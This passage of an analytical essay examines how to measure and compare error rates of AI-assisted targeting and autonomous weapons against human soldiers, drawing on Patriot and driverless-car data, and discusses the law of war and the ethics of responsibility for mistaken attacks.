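Independent information is probably the most important thing an army can give a reviewer, and it does not have to come from a person. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have flagged the school in Minab for someone to investigate. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had missed.

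The order in which reviewers see the information may matter too. An analyst who first sees a building labelled "naval facility" may mistake a school's football pitch for a parade ground. An army could copy the aircraft experiments and have her describe the building from recent images before she sees the database label. If she writes "school" and the label is "naval facility", somebody has to explain the difference.

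Reviewers need enough time to look for such information and to follow up on anything that does not fit. The 2019 remark about Minab was almost seven years old, but someone would have had to search a separate system to find it. Extra time helps little if people spend it watching the same suspicious car, as the American team in Kabul did.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Participants in the aircraft experiments risked nothing by disagreeing with the AI, but an officer who delays approving a target on the eve of a war may have to justify the delay to impatient superiors. A reviewer should be able to stop an attack by showing that the evidence is out of date, without having to prove that the building is a school. Otherwise, an attack could go ahead because information is missing.

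Practice on known errors would address the complacency that comes from working with an accurate machine. An army could add false entries, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, to a training list and count how many its reviewers rejected. Those counts would also provide measured catch rates to replace the invented ones of 80 and 10 per cent. The false entries would have to be as convincing as real mistakes, and the list would need plenty of valid targets so that reviewers could not score well by rejecting everything.

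The cadets' results suggest that training can help, but Kahn and colleagues did not test which part of it works. Scores on the practice pictures did not predict who would follow bad advice.

Nobody approves each attack by an autonomous weapon, so most of the checking must happen before launch, when people choose the target profile and the area. A supervisor watching the weapon after launch can help only if he has time to intervene and a view of the scene that doesn't come from the weapon. A guard whose screen shows only the words "hostile vehicle" is no better able to catch errors than the reviewer who caught 10 mistakes in 100. Letting him see the road would probably catch more errors than giving a second guard the same screen.

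## How to compare two error rates fairly

An army needs two error rates that measure the same thing to tell whether a checkpoint gun and a guard who can see the road together shoot fewer innocent drivers than guards alone would. Most of the choices that make these rates comparable come before the first trial: what the task is, which errors to count, what unit to count them in, and which conditions to test.

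### The same task and the same unit

People and machines should face the same cases. For the checkpoint, testers could hire drivers to approach a barrier on a closed range, some playing bombers and others playing fathers who have missed the sign, and score every decision as in a shooting simulator. The approaches must be new to the guards and absent from the gun's training data. The guards should be the sort of people the army would post there, near the end of a normal shift, with their usual binoculars and radio. Giving them only a still photograph and two seconds would test the gun against guards who lack most of what they use on duty.

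Counting errors per encounter is fairer than counting them per decision. An encounter covers one car from the moment it comes into view until it stops, passes or comes under fire. The gun's software might reassess a car 30 times a second, or 270 times during a nine-second approach. If it fires on one innocent car in 100, testers who count every reassessment as a decision will report roughly one error in 27,000 decisions. A guard who also fires on one innocent car in 100, but decides once per car, will seem 270 times worse.

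Even then, testers can calculate an error rate by dividing the number of errors by any of several totals. The table gives invented results for human guards and an autonomous gun that each meet 10,000 cars, 40 of which carry bombers.

| | Guards | Gun |
|---|---|---|
| Cars fired on | 20 | 40 |
| Innocent cars fired on | 5 | 6 |
| Civilians killed | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong attacks per 10,000 cars | 5 | 6 |
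| Share of attacks that were wrong | 25% | 15% |

A larger share of the gun's attacks are right, mainly because it stops 34 bombers while the guards stop 15. But it also fires on slightly more innocent cars and kills almost twice as many civilians, perhaps because it uses heavier ammunition.

The number of wrong attacks per innocent car is the best of these measures for comparing how well the gun and the guards read the scene. The share of attacks that were wrong also depends on how many bombers use the road. The number of deaths depends on the ammunition and on how many people are in each car, so a weapon could misread more often and still kill fewer people. An army choosing between the gun and the guards still needs to know the number of deaths.

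### Moving the firing threshold

An army can choose how confident a classifier must be before the weapon fires, so the same machine has different error rates at different settings. The next table gives invented results for a test in which the machine and a human crew judged the same 100 rocket launchers and 900 lorries.

| Firing threshold | Launchers missed | Lorries attacked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
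| 50% | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| 80% | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 90% | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 95% | 35 | 2 | 37 |
| Human crew | 20 | 9 | 29 |

Raising the threshold makes the machine miss more launchers (false negatives) and attack fewer lorries (false positives). At 80 per cent, the machine makes 28 mistakes to the crew's 29, so its maker could truthfully advertise fewer mistakes, even though it attacks twice as many lorries as the crew. At 90 per cent, the machine is better than the crew because it misses the same number of launchers and attacks three fewer lorries.

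Testers can compare a machine and a crew fairly by adjusting the machine until its rate of one kind of error matches the crew's, then comparing their rates of the other kind. They can also plot the machine's two error rates at every setting, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the crew's result falls on the worse side of the curve, some setting of the machine beats the crew on both kinds of error.

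Human crews also have a threshold for firing, though it can't be read directly as a machine's setting can. A crew ordered to fire only when certain will miss more launchers but fire on fewer lorries. Testers should try the crew under more than one set of orders, or they may credit the machine with an improvement that the army could have achieved by changing the crew's orders.

A test can measure how often each setting makes each error, but the best setting also depends on how bad each error is. Bo thinks preventing false positives is arguably as important as preventing false negatives, because the law of war balances military necessity against humanity. If the two errors in the table count equally, the best of the four settings is 90 per cent. If attacking a lorry is five times as bad as missing a launcher, the best is 95 per cent.

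### When almost everything in the sky is friendly

A test with one launcher for every nine lorries overstates how reliable the machine's alarms will be if real targets are much rarer in the field. In the Iraq war, for example, Patriots had nine incoming missiles to engage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had detected every missile and raised a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of sorties, 41 of its 50 alarms, or 82 per cent, would have been false.

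The same system would appear very accurate in a trial with 500 missiles and 500 aircraft, where it would raise on average 500 true alarms and 0.5 false ones. For half of its alarms to be true in Iraq, it would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.02 per cent, or one false alarm in roughly 4,600 sorties.

The 0.1 per cent is invented, and a crew may stop a false alarm before it leads to a shot. The Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate per sortie is very low, but the Patriots engaged only nine missiles, so about two in eleven of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

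Counting sorties also simplifies how often Patriot units observed friendly aircraft, because some aircraft never came near a battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board pointed out that with 60 Patriot units in the field, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If each unit had observed each sortie once, there would have been 2.46 million observations, and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per observation would have produced 2,460 false alarms. This calculation doesn't show how the false alarms would have clustered, and a shared fault could have caused many of them at once.

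The assumption that the system detected every missile is doubtful too. The Army claimed nine interceptions in nine attempts. But according to *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), an article on Military.com, the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches, and an analyst called the claim "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". The Arms Control Association noted that the Army did not fully explain why the system failed to target several of the other missiles. The Defense Science Board counted only missiles that threatened areas the Patriots had orders to defend, and the Patriots engaged all nine of those. Because the nine-out-of-nine figure covers only the missiles the Patriots were supposed to stop, it should not serve as a detection rate for everything Iraq fired.

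Testers can avoid much of this trouble by reporting false positives and false negatives separately, each as a share of the cases where it could occur. A commander can then apply both rates to the mix of friends and enemies she expects, and do the same for her human crews.

### Clear cases and degraded ones

Suppose a machine errs in 1 per cent of clear cases and 15 per cent of degraded ones, when there is smoke, rain or partial cover. A person errs in 3 per cent and 6 per cent. If $d$ is the share of cases that are degraded, their overall error rates in per cent are:

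$$\text{machine} = 1 + 14d \qquad \text{person} = 3 + 3d$$

The two error rates are equal when $11d = 2$, so $d$ is about 0.18. With these invented figures, the machine is better overall only if fewer than about 18 per cent of cases are degraded.

| Degraded cases | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 4.5% |

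A maker could get either result from accurate data by choosing the weather for the test. Service records can mislead in the same way unintentionally. If an army puts guns on quiet roads where 10 per cent of cases are degraded, and keeps guards on roads where half are, the recorded error rate will be 2.4 per cent for the guns and 4.5 per cent for the guards. The guns would err in 8 per cent of cases on the guards' roads, so replacing the remaining guards would increase mistakes there, although a minister reading the records might conclude that it would nearly halve them.

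The army might make even fewer errors by using both the machine and a person. If 30 per cent of cases are degraded, letting the machine handle the clear cases and a person the rest would give an overall error rate of 2.5 per cent, lower than either achieves alone. But this requires a way to identify the degraded cases, and software that assigns high confidence to wrong answers may not pass the hardest ones to a person.

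### How many trials are enough

A weapon that makes no mistakes in 50 trials may still make too many in use. If its true error rate is $p$, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a 1 per cent error rate would pass by luck less than 5 per cent of the time:

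$$(1 - 0.01)^n < 0.05$$

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon's error rate is below 1 per cent takes at least 299 trials, all error-free. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes at least 2,995 error-free trials. If testers can stage 20 realistic approaches to a checkpoint in a day, the first test will take 15 days and the second about 150.

A good weapon can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only about a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 trials without an error. Testers can allow for one error if they plan a longer test from the start, in this case 473 trials. They should not start again after each failure, because a weapon whose error rate is exactly 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and if it takes the test 14 times, it is more likely than not to pass at least once. Testers who report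 a pass should therefore also report every other attempt.

Comparing a machine with people takes more trials, since both rates are uncertain. A common formula for the number needed on each side is:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of finding a difference where none exists, at 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, at 80 per cent. For error rates of 1 and 2 per cent, the formula gives about 2,300 trials each for the machine and the people. For 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, it gives about 23,500 each.

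Testing the weapon and the human on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, because the comparison depends only on cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the more accurate one fails only on cases that the other also gets wrong, about 800 shared cases would be enough to distinguish a 1 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one. If their errors are unrelated, using the same cases hardly reduces the number needed.

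These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Three hundred photographs of one lorry in the same afternoon light are closer to a single trial than to 300. Testers also have to choose trials that resemble the war, since no number of trials in sunshine will measure errors in fog.

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but it includes only the difficulties that somebody has built into it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation. Tests on physical equipment then exposed gaps. A sensible programme would use simulation to search for failures and expensive live trials to check the simulation's predictions.

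### When the weapon or the war changes

If engineers then retrain the software, the army's 2,995 clean trials apply only to the old version. The new version may be better on average and still fail on vehicles that the old one recognised. Running both versions on a fixed set of test scenes will catch some of these failures. Testers should keep part of the set secret, because engineers who see the scenes may tune the software to them.

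American testing methods were developed for slower and more predictable weapons. According to Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a programme took an average of 91 months to go from the first analysis of requirements to a system ready for use. The military approved systems only after testing, but its standard tests suited software that followed fixed rules. Lewis warned that a system that learns may change after it passes its tests. He also wanted testers to examine what happens when a weapon loses contact with its operators, because people in war often correct ordinary misunderstandings as they keep talking.

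The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and for new tests when changes alter the way a system operates. Brookings reports that in the early 2020s the Pentagon's AI centre awarded 79 companies contracts worth up to $15 million each to develop ways of testing AI. But Farrell and her co-authors, writing after a workshop of specialists in reliable robots, call the assurance of autonomous systems unresolved, partly because nobody can fully model an unpredictable environment.

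Old test results are less reliable in a new theatre, even if the software stays the same, because the proportions of real targets and degraded cases change. If the testers recorded separate error rates for clear and degraded cases, the army can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix. It cannot do so for conditions the tests left out, such as snow or local lorries with an unfamiliar shape.

Lewis would therefore certify a weapon only for the settings in which it has shown it can tell targets from everything else. A system might reliably distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner but be useless at distinguishing an insurgent without a uniform from a villager who carries a gun to protect himself. He suggests comparing its performance in each setting with that of existing systems that rely on human decisions. This seems right, and it means a weapon's certificate should state the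 date, software version and place as well as the error rate.

Lewis also wants armies to keep measuring after the weapon enters service. Analysts in Afghanistan studied several hundred incidents to learn what was causing civilian casualties, then repeated the work as the enemy changed tactics. They found a flaw in the force's guidance that had survived four earlier versions and that a trial before the war would not have revealed.

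### What driverless cars can teach

Driverless cars are the nearest civilian precedent, because they have taken over a dangerous task from people and their operators must report crashes to a regulator. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison in July 2026.

American rules make operators of driverless cars report even a light scrape, while many drivers who dent a bumper never call the police. Comparing raw crash counts would therefore have made the driverless cars look far worse than they were. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads and judged only 22 per cent serious enough to have led to a police report if people had been driving.

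To calculate a crash rate, the researchers also needed to know how far the cars had driven. Only Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had published enough mileage, so they had to leave the other companies out. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million miles, and human drivers in the same places had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's 68 per cent lower.

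That average combines very different results from different cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Over that distance, people driving at the overall human rate would have had about two crashes, so one crash more or fewer would have changed the result greatly.

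Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. The company has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data behind it, and IIHS found a similar reduction of 81 per cent. Part of Waymo's 82 per cent comes from raising the human rate to allow for an official estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police. If Waymo did this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the reduction would be about 74 per cent without the correction. The cars would still do much better than human drivers, but a correction of that size could reverse the result of a closer comparison.

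Waymo also explains how counting in different units can make equal crash rates look different. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. If testers divide human crashes by total miles, but count every crash involving a driverless car against that car's own miles, the driverless car will look twice as dangerous as an equally safe human driver. Researchers comparing drones with human pilots would make the same mistake if they counted a joint attack by three aircraft once for the pilots but three times for the drones.

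The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to measure the change from the present situation. Insurance data allow a somewhat tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. An army could likewise compare its autonomous gun with the guards it has now, or with guards who have better sensors and more sleep. The second comparison is the right one if the army could afford either the gun or the improvements for its guards.

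Crash injury rates can mislead when some of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have. (ADS stands for automated driving systems.) Among broadly comparable crashes, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent for human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. Among those with passengers the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. If researchers counted every casualty, a robot sentry would also look safer because it has no crew to wound. That is an advantage to the army, but it isn't evidence that the robot recognises civilians better than a human does.

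Counting tows can also distort the comparison. Companies tow any driverless car that can't continue driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Treating every tow as a sign of a serious crash made reversing accidents look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. The difference disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

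The companies' descriptions of crashes also favoured the companies. Jang used a language model to classify written reports and compared its answers with separate data on which parts of the vehicles had touched. Those data showed the automated car striking the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the companies' accounts. An army's incident reports are probably more likely to mislead in this way, because there may be no contact data to check the account of a soldier who honestly mistook a farmer for a fighter.

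War lacks much of what made it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. No regulator compels armies to publish their mistakes, and nobody records how often soldiers or weapons could have fired, which would be the equivalent of miles driven. A crash usually leaves two damaged vehicles and people who want compensation, so police and insurers keep records that the car's operator doesn't control, whereas the attacker may write the only report of an air strike. Conditions also change much less on roads than on battlefields, and other drivers rarely try to make a driverless car crash.

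Waymo does not yet have enough driverless miles to judge fatal crashes separately. It also pools results from many versions of its software, because dividing them would leave too few crashes for each version. An army that wanted to compare deaths caused by one version of a weapon would have far less data. It could start by recording every encounter, including those in which the weapon or soldier held fire, and keeping the sensor data for outside investigators to check.

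### Fewer mistakes per attack, but more attacks

An army that adopts a weapon with a lower error rate may still kill more people by mistake if it attacks more often. Suppose it makes 100 attacks a month and 4 of them strike the wrong target, an error rate of 4 per cent. New software then halves the rate to 2 per cent but speeds up the work so much that the army makes 500 attacks a month, and 10 of them strike the wrong target. At these rates, the software reduces the number of mistakes only if the army makes fewer than 200 attacks a month.

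Waymo considers the same objection to driverless cars, which might encourage people to travel more. It argues that driving would have to increase by more than 80 per cent to cancel out a reduction in crashes of over 80 per cent. Waymo understates its case. If cars crash 80 per cent less often per mile, people would have to travel five times as far to bring the number of crashes back to its old level, which is unlikely.

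Maven sped up target preparation for the war against Iran so much that a fivefold increase in attacks is easier to imagine. The extra attacks may also be mistaken more often, because an army usually strikes the targets it is surest of first. As the list grows, a larger share of the remaining candidates may be innocent. The error rate that testers measured on the first 100 targets could then understate the rate for the next 400.

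More attacks do not always mean more deaths overall, because they may replace heavier bombing or end a war sooner. To check whether they do, an army would have to compare total civilian deaths in similar campaigns, and no two campaigns are similar enough to give a precise answer. Before buying the new weapon, the army can at least multiply the number of attacks it expects to make with it by the weapon's error rate, and compare the result with the number of mistakes it makes now.

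## What law and ethics ask of a mistaken attack

An army may estimate that a new weapon would kill six innocent drivers a year where its soldiers now kill ten. It still has to decide whether six is acceptable, and the law of war sets no acceptable number. The law applies to each attack separately, and much depends on what the attackers knew and how hard they tried to find out more.

### Checking the target

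The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that Heller relies on when discussing surrender. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians or civilian objects. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they have made a mistake. Article 50(1) requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places such as schools and houses.

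None of these articles specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. An engineer could not turn this standard into a firing threshold. If a classifier labels a lorry "launcher, 94 per cent", the implied chance of error is 6 per cent, but the real chance may be far higher if the classifier is badly calibrated.

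The word "feasible" also leaves room for argument. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its Law of War Manual includes a duty to take feasible precautions. The manual describes the standard as "due regard for civilian casualties, not an absolute requirement to do everything possible", according to *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), by Yale international law scholar Oona Hathaway and investigative journalist Azmat Khan.

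Courts consider the facts as they appeared to the commander at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic on charges that included laying waste to northern Norway as his troops retreated. He had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because, given the information he had, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

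An honest belief may not be enough if it is unreasonable. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whom Hathaway and Khan discuss, illustrates this with two NATO attacks on Yugoslavia in 1999. In one, a pilot aimed at a railway bridge, not knowing that a train was about to cross it, and hit the train. He saw that the bridge was still standing, fired again and hit the train a second time. Ten people died. The international prosecutor took no action, although the committee advising her was divided over whether the second shot was reckless. The other attack was the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Milanovic thinks was an honest but probably unreasonable mistake, because planners could have taken many precautions against it. On his reading, a mistaken attack breaks the rules on precautions if the mistake was unreasonable, but not otherwise.

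An autonomous weapon has no beliefs, so a court would have to examine what the people who designed, approved and activated it believed. Suppose the checkpoint gun kills several drivers who were speeding home before a curfew. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, the commander may have broken no rule. But if she switches the gun on again the next evening with the same target profile, she knows it will probably kill more drivers like them. She can't call any new deaths a reasonable mistake, even though the gun is working exactly as it did before.

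### A weapon that is wrong half the time

Bo asks whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make an autonomous weapon inherently indiscriminate. The nearest rule is Article 51(4), which prohibits attacks using a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". It sets no maximum error rate, and a sensible one would be hard to choose.

One difficulty is that the share of alarms that are false depends on where an army uses the weapon. The same car detector can raise mostly false alarms on a road with few attackers and mostly true ones on a road with many. A limit of 50 per cent would prohibit the detector on the first road and allow it on the second. That may be the right result, but it is a judgement about how an army uses the detector, not about the detector.

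Errors also differ in how much harm they do. A ship's gun that fired half its bursts at decoys and seabirds would have an error rate of 50 per cent but might never hurt a civilian. A munition that mistook one ambulance in a hundred for a launcher would be far worse.

Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bo quotes, does not think an army has done enough if it claims that its people and machines are right 99.9 per cent of the time but cannot explain how they apply the law in the remaining cases. At that rate, ten of every 10,000 attacks would be wrong. These could be ten unrelated accidents in bad weather, or ten ambulances that the software mistook for the same type of military vehicle. In the second case a commander could prevent the deaths by keeping the weapon away from hospitals, but only if she knew about the pattern, which the average does not show.

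The objection is weaker if it means that an army must explain every error before it uses a weapon. Nobody could explain every error soldiers make either, and the petty officer on the *Vincennes* never convincingly explained why he saw the airliner descending. An army can reasonably investigate the errors it finds, look for what they have in common and restrict the weapon accordingly.

### Four standards and one weapon

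The law sets no acceptable error rate, so people who argue about autonomous weapons have to take a standard from elsewhere. The most lenient is that the weapon should be as good as people. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) requires only that it match the average performance of systems with a person in the loop, such as drones, at obeying the laws of war. The argument is that states would then be obliged to use it, because fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm or carry the guilt of killing, and civilians would be no worse off.

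Cummings, who proposed certifying weapons before use, wants them to be clearly better than people. That margin allows for errors in the tests and for faults that make many weapons fail at once. Another approach is to keep the error rate as low as practicable, whatever people achieve, which resembles the legal duty to take feasible precautions. Finally, a government could set a fixed limit on errors, which would apply however badly people perform and could be as strict as zero.

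Suppose a munition designed to attack rocket launchers hits the wrong vehicle in 4 of every 1,000 attacks, and human crews do so in 10. A second camera, which the army can afford, would reduce the munition's errors to 2. In this example, "clearly better" means no more than half the human rate, and the ceiling is 1 error per 1,000 attacks. The last column shows what happens if the army gives the crews a better camera too and their errors fall to 3.

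| Standard | Munition 4, crews 10 | Munition 2, crews 10 | Munition 2, crews 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as people | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Clearly better than people | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| As low as practicable | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Fixed ceiling | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The munition as built passes both comparisons with people, so under either one the army could save the price of a camera and accept two more wrong attacks in every 1,000. The practicability standard would rule this out. On its own, however, it would allow a munition that made 30 errors per 1,000 if nobody knew how to improve it, even though crews made only 10.

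The "clearly better" standard gives an odd result in the last column, where the munition is as accurate as before but fails because the crews have improved. That makes sense if the margin covers uncertainty about which is safer. It makes less sense if the tests are thorough enough to remove that doubt, because rejecting the munition would then mean choosing 3 wrong attacks over 2.

The munition always exceeds the error ceiling, and the crews would too if the army applied it to them. If the army bans the munition and sends the crews instead, more innocent people die. A ceiling saves lives only if the army would otherwise call off the attack, or if engineers build a better weapon to meet it. A ceiling can also be too lenient. In a task where people make 0.2 errors per 1,000, such as guarding an empty stretch of sea, a weapon that made 0.8 would meet the ceiling despite making four times as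 many errors as the people it replaced.

The practicability standard should apply to people as well as machines. If the benchmark were an army's existing crews, an army that trained its crews badly would have a lower standard to meet.

### Tolerable failure

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller combine two of these standards. They say a weapon must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They reject the argument from total lives saved, which most defenders of autonomous weapons use, because it would allow an army to sacrifice some people for the benefit of others.

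Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and he asks whom a court should try for the crime. He argues that the designers are not responsible because the machine learns and acts in ways they did not specify, that the commander is not responsible because he could not control what it did, and that nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies may not use such weapons, because someone must be responsible for each killing in war.

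Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but this does not excuse the adults who armed him and led him into battle. Likewise, people who deploy a machine that is not competent to fight are responsible for what it does.

Some writers apply the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must have, to machines that are competent but imperfect. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger could have done more good elsewhere.

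For some products, one failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. If regulators accept that a malaria drug will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate, only the figures for everyone who took the drug can show whether it meets that limit. Simpson and Müller think a weapon could be similar. If it attacked, for example, one civilian for every 100 fighters, and morality required no greater reliability, the civilian's death would be tragic but nobody would be to blame. Somebody might still owe the family compensation, as the drug's maker might owe it to a patient who hallucinated.

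One objection is that civilians never agreed to the risk. A patient takes a drug for his own benefit, while an army that sends machines protects its own soldiers and leaves the risk with civilians on the other side. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and adopt a principle from the philosopher James Lenman, that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions aimed at the safety of each person affected and be able to justify the risk to each of them.

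Their figures show how this differs from counting deaths. Imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shifted risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

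Shifting the risk causes fewer deaths than reducing it equally, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of everyone else. The unequal reduction leaves nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think a good autonomous weapon would be like the unequal reduction, because it would eliminate the risk to soldiers and reduce the risk to civilians. Sharing the gain equally would be fairer, but the technology does not make that possible. The baseline for civilians is the danger they already face from human soldiers, not the safety of peacetime. Similarly, a dam exposes the villagers below it to a new risk of collapse, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than when the river flooded naturally.

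### From ten deaths to six

The argument is harder to apply when the weapon changes which civilians die. Suppose 10,000 townspeople and 1,000 herders live in a valley. Soldiers mistakenly kill ten townspeople a year but no herders, whose feed trailers they recognise. An autonomous weapon would kill no townspeople, but it would kill six herders a year because it would mistake some of their trailers for rocket launchers.

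The average risk in the valley would fall from about 1 in 1,100 to about 1 in 1,800. If the army treats the valley's civilians as a single group, the weapon meets Simpson and Müller's condition that it be less dangerous than soldiers. But each herder's risk would rise from zero to 6 in 1,000, six times what the townspeople face now. This is the shifted risk from the table. Nobody could justify it to a herder by pointing to his own interests, so the weapon violates the principle behind their argument, even though the total risk has fallen. To satisfy that principle, their condition has to hold for each group of civilians separately.

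Small changes to the case would change the verdict. If six of the ten people soldiers now kill were herders, the weapon would save four townspeople and make nobody worse off. If everyone in the valley drove to town on some days and herded animals on others, they would all share the lower risk. Deaths fall from ten to six in every version, so an army needs to know who is dying as well as how many.

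Somebody who judges weapons by their results would accept the original version, because rejecting it would mean four more deaths every year. That is a serious objection, and it becomes stronger as the difference grows. Few people would want soldiers to kill 1,000 townspeople to spare six herders. But an army rarely has only these two choices. It could train the software on feed trailers or keep the weapon off the grazing land, and it would have to try, because it is required to make the risk as low as feasible.

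### Who answers for the deaths that remain

Even a weapon that met all these standards would sometimes kill innocent people, and critics object that nobody would be held responsible for their deaths. Heller replies that nobody is held responsible for many such deaths now. In passages that Bo quotes, he gives the examples of a soldier who attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank" and one who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions, neither of whom is a criminal. Heller thinks an accountability gap should count against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the existing gap with human soldiers, and he expects it to be smaller because he thinks the weapons will misidentify fewer targets.

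According to Hathaway and Khan, an honest mistake about whether someone is a civilian rules out a conviction at the International Criminal Court, even if the mistake was unreasonable. Other courts have been stricter. Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that this covers recklessness, though not mere negligence. A reckless attacker knows there is a serious risk that the target is civilian and attacks anyway, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed.

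The difference between intent and recklessness matters in cases like the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 patients and staff. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because nobody involved had known that the building was a hospital. In Opinio Juris' *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (2016), the law professor Jens Ohlin worries that if recklessness were enough for the crime of intentionally attacking civilians, prosecutors could also charge commanders who attack a lawful target knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Commanders often make such attacks, and the law permits them if the deaths are not excessive. Ohlin would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

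Hathaway and Khan consider lawful collateral damage a separate issue, and the distinction seems workable. A commander who bombs a launcher and expects to kill two bystanders has established what she is attacking, while a reckless commander does not care whether the target is a launcher. Ohlin's separate crime would at least make this distinction explicit.

Bo's main answer to Heller is that a gap in the present law should be closed rather than extended to new weapons. She expects courts to pay more attention to people who failed to supervise a system, and to the risks they could have foreseen. She also warns against blaming whoever was closest. Studies of aviation accidents found that people kept holding pilots responsible even as automation took over more of the flying. A court could make the same mistake with a guard whose screen shows only the words "hostile vehicle".

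Hathaway and Khan studied more than 1,300 American military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. They found the same kinds of error again and again, which undermines the idea that unpunished mistakes are simply bad luck. As far as they know, no American service member has ever faced criminal punishment for such an error. The person who prepares a target can blame the commander for wanting a low casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the estimate. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, likewise argue that talk of "honest errors" excuses people who deserve blame. Hathaway and Khan address autonomous weapons only in a note, which asks whether someone would have a duty to fix an AI system that kills civilians by mistake.

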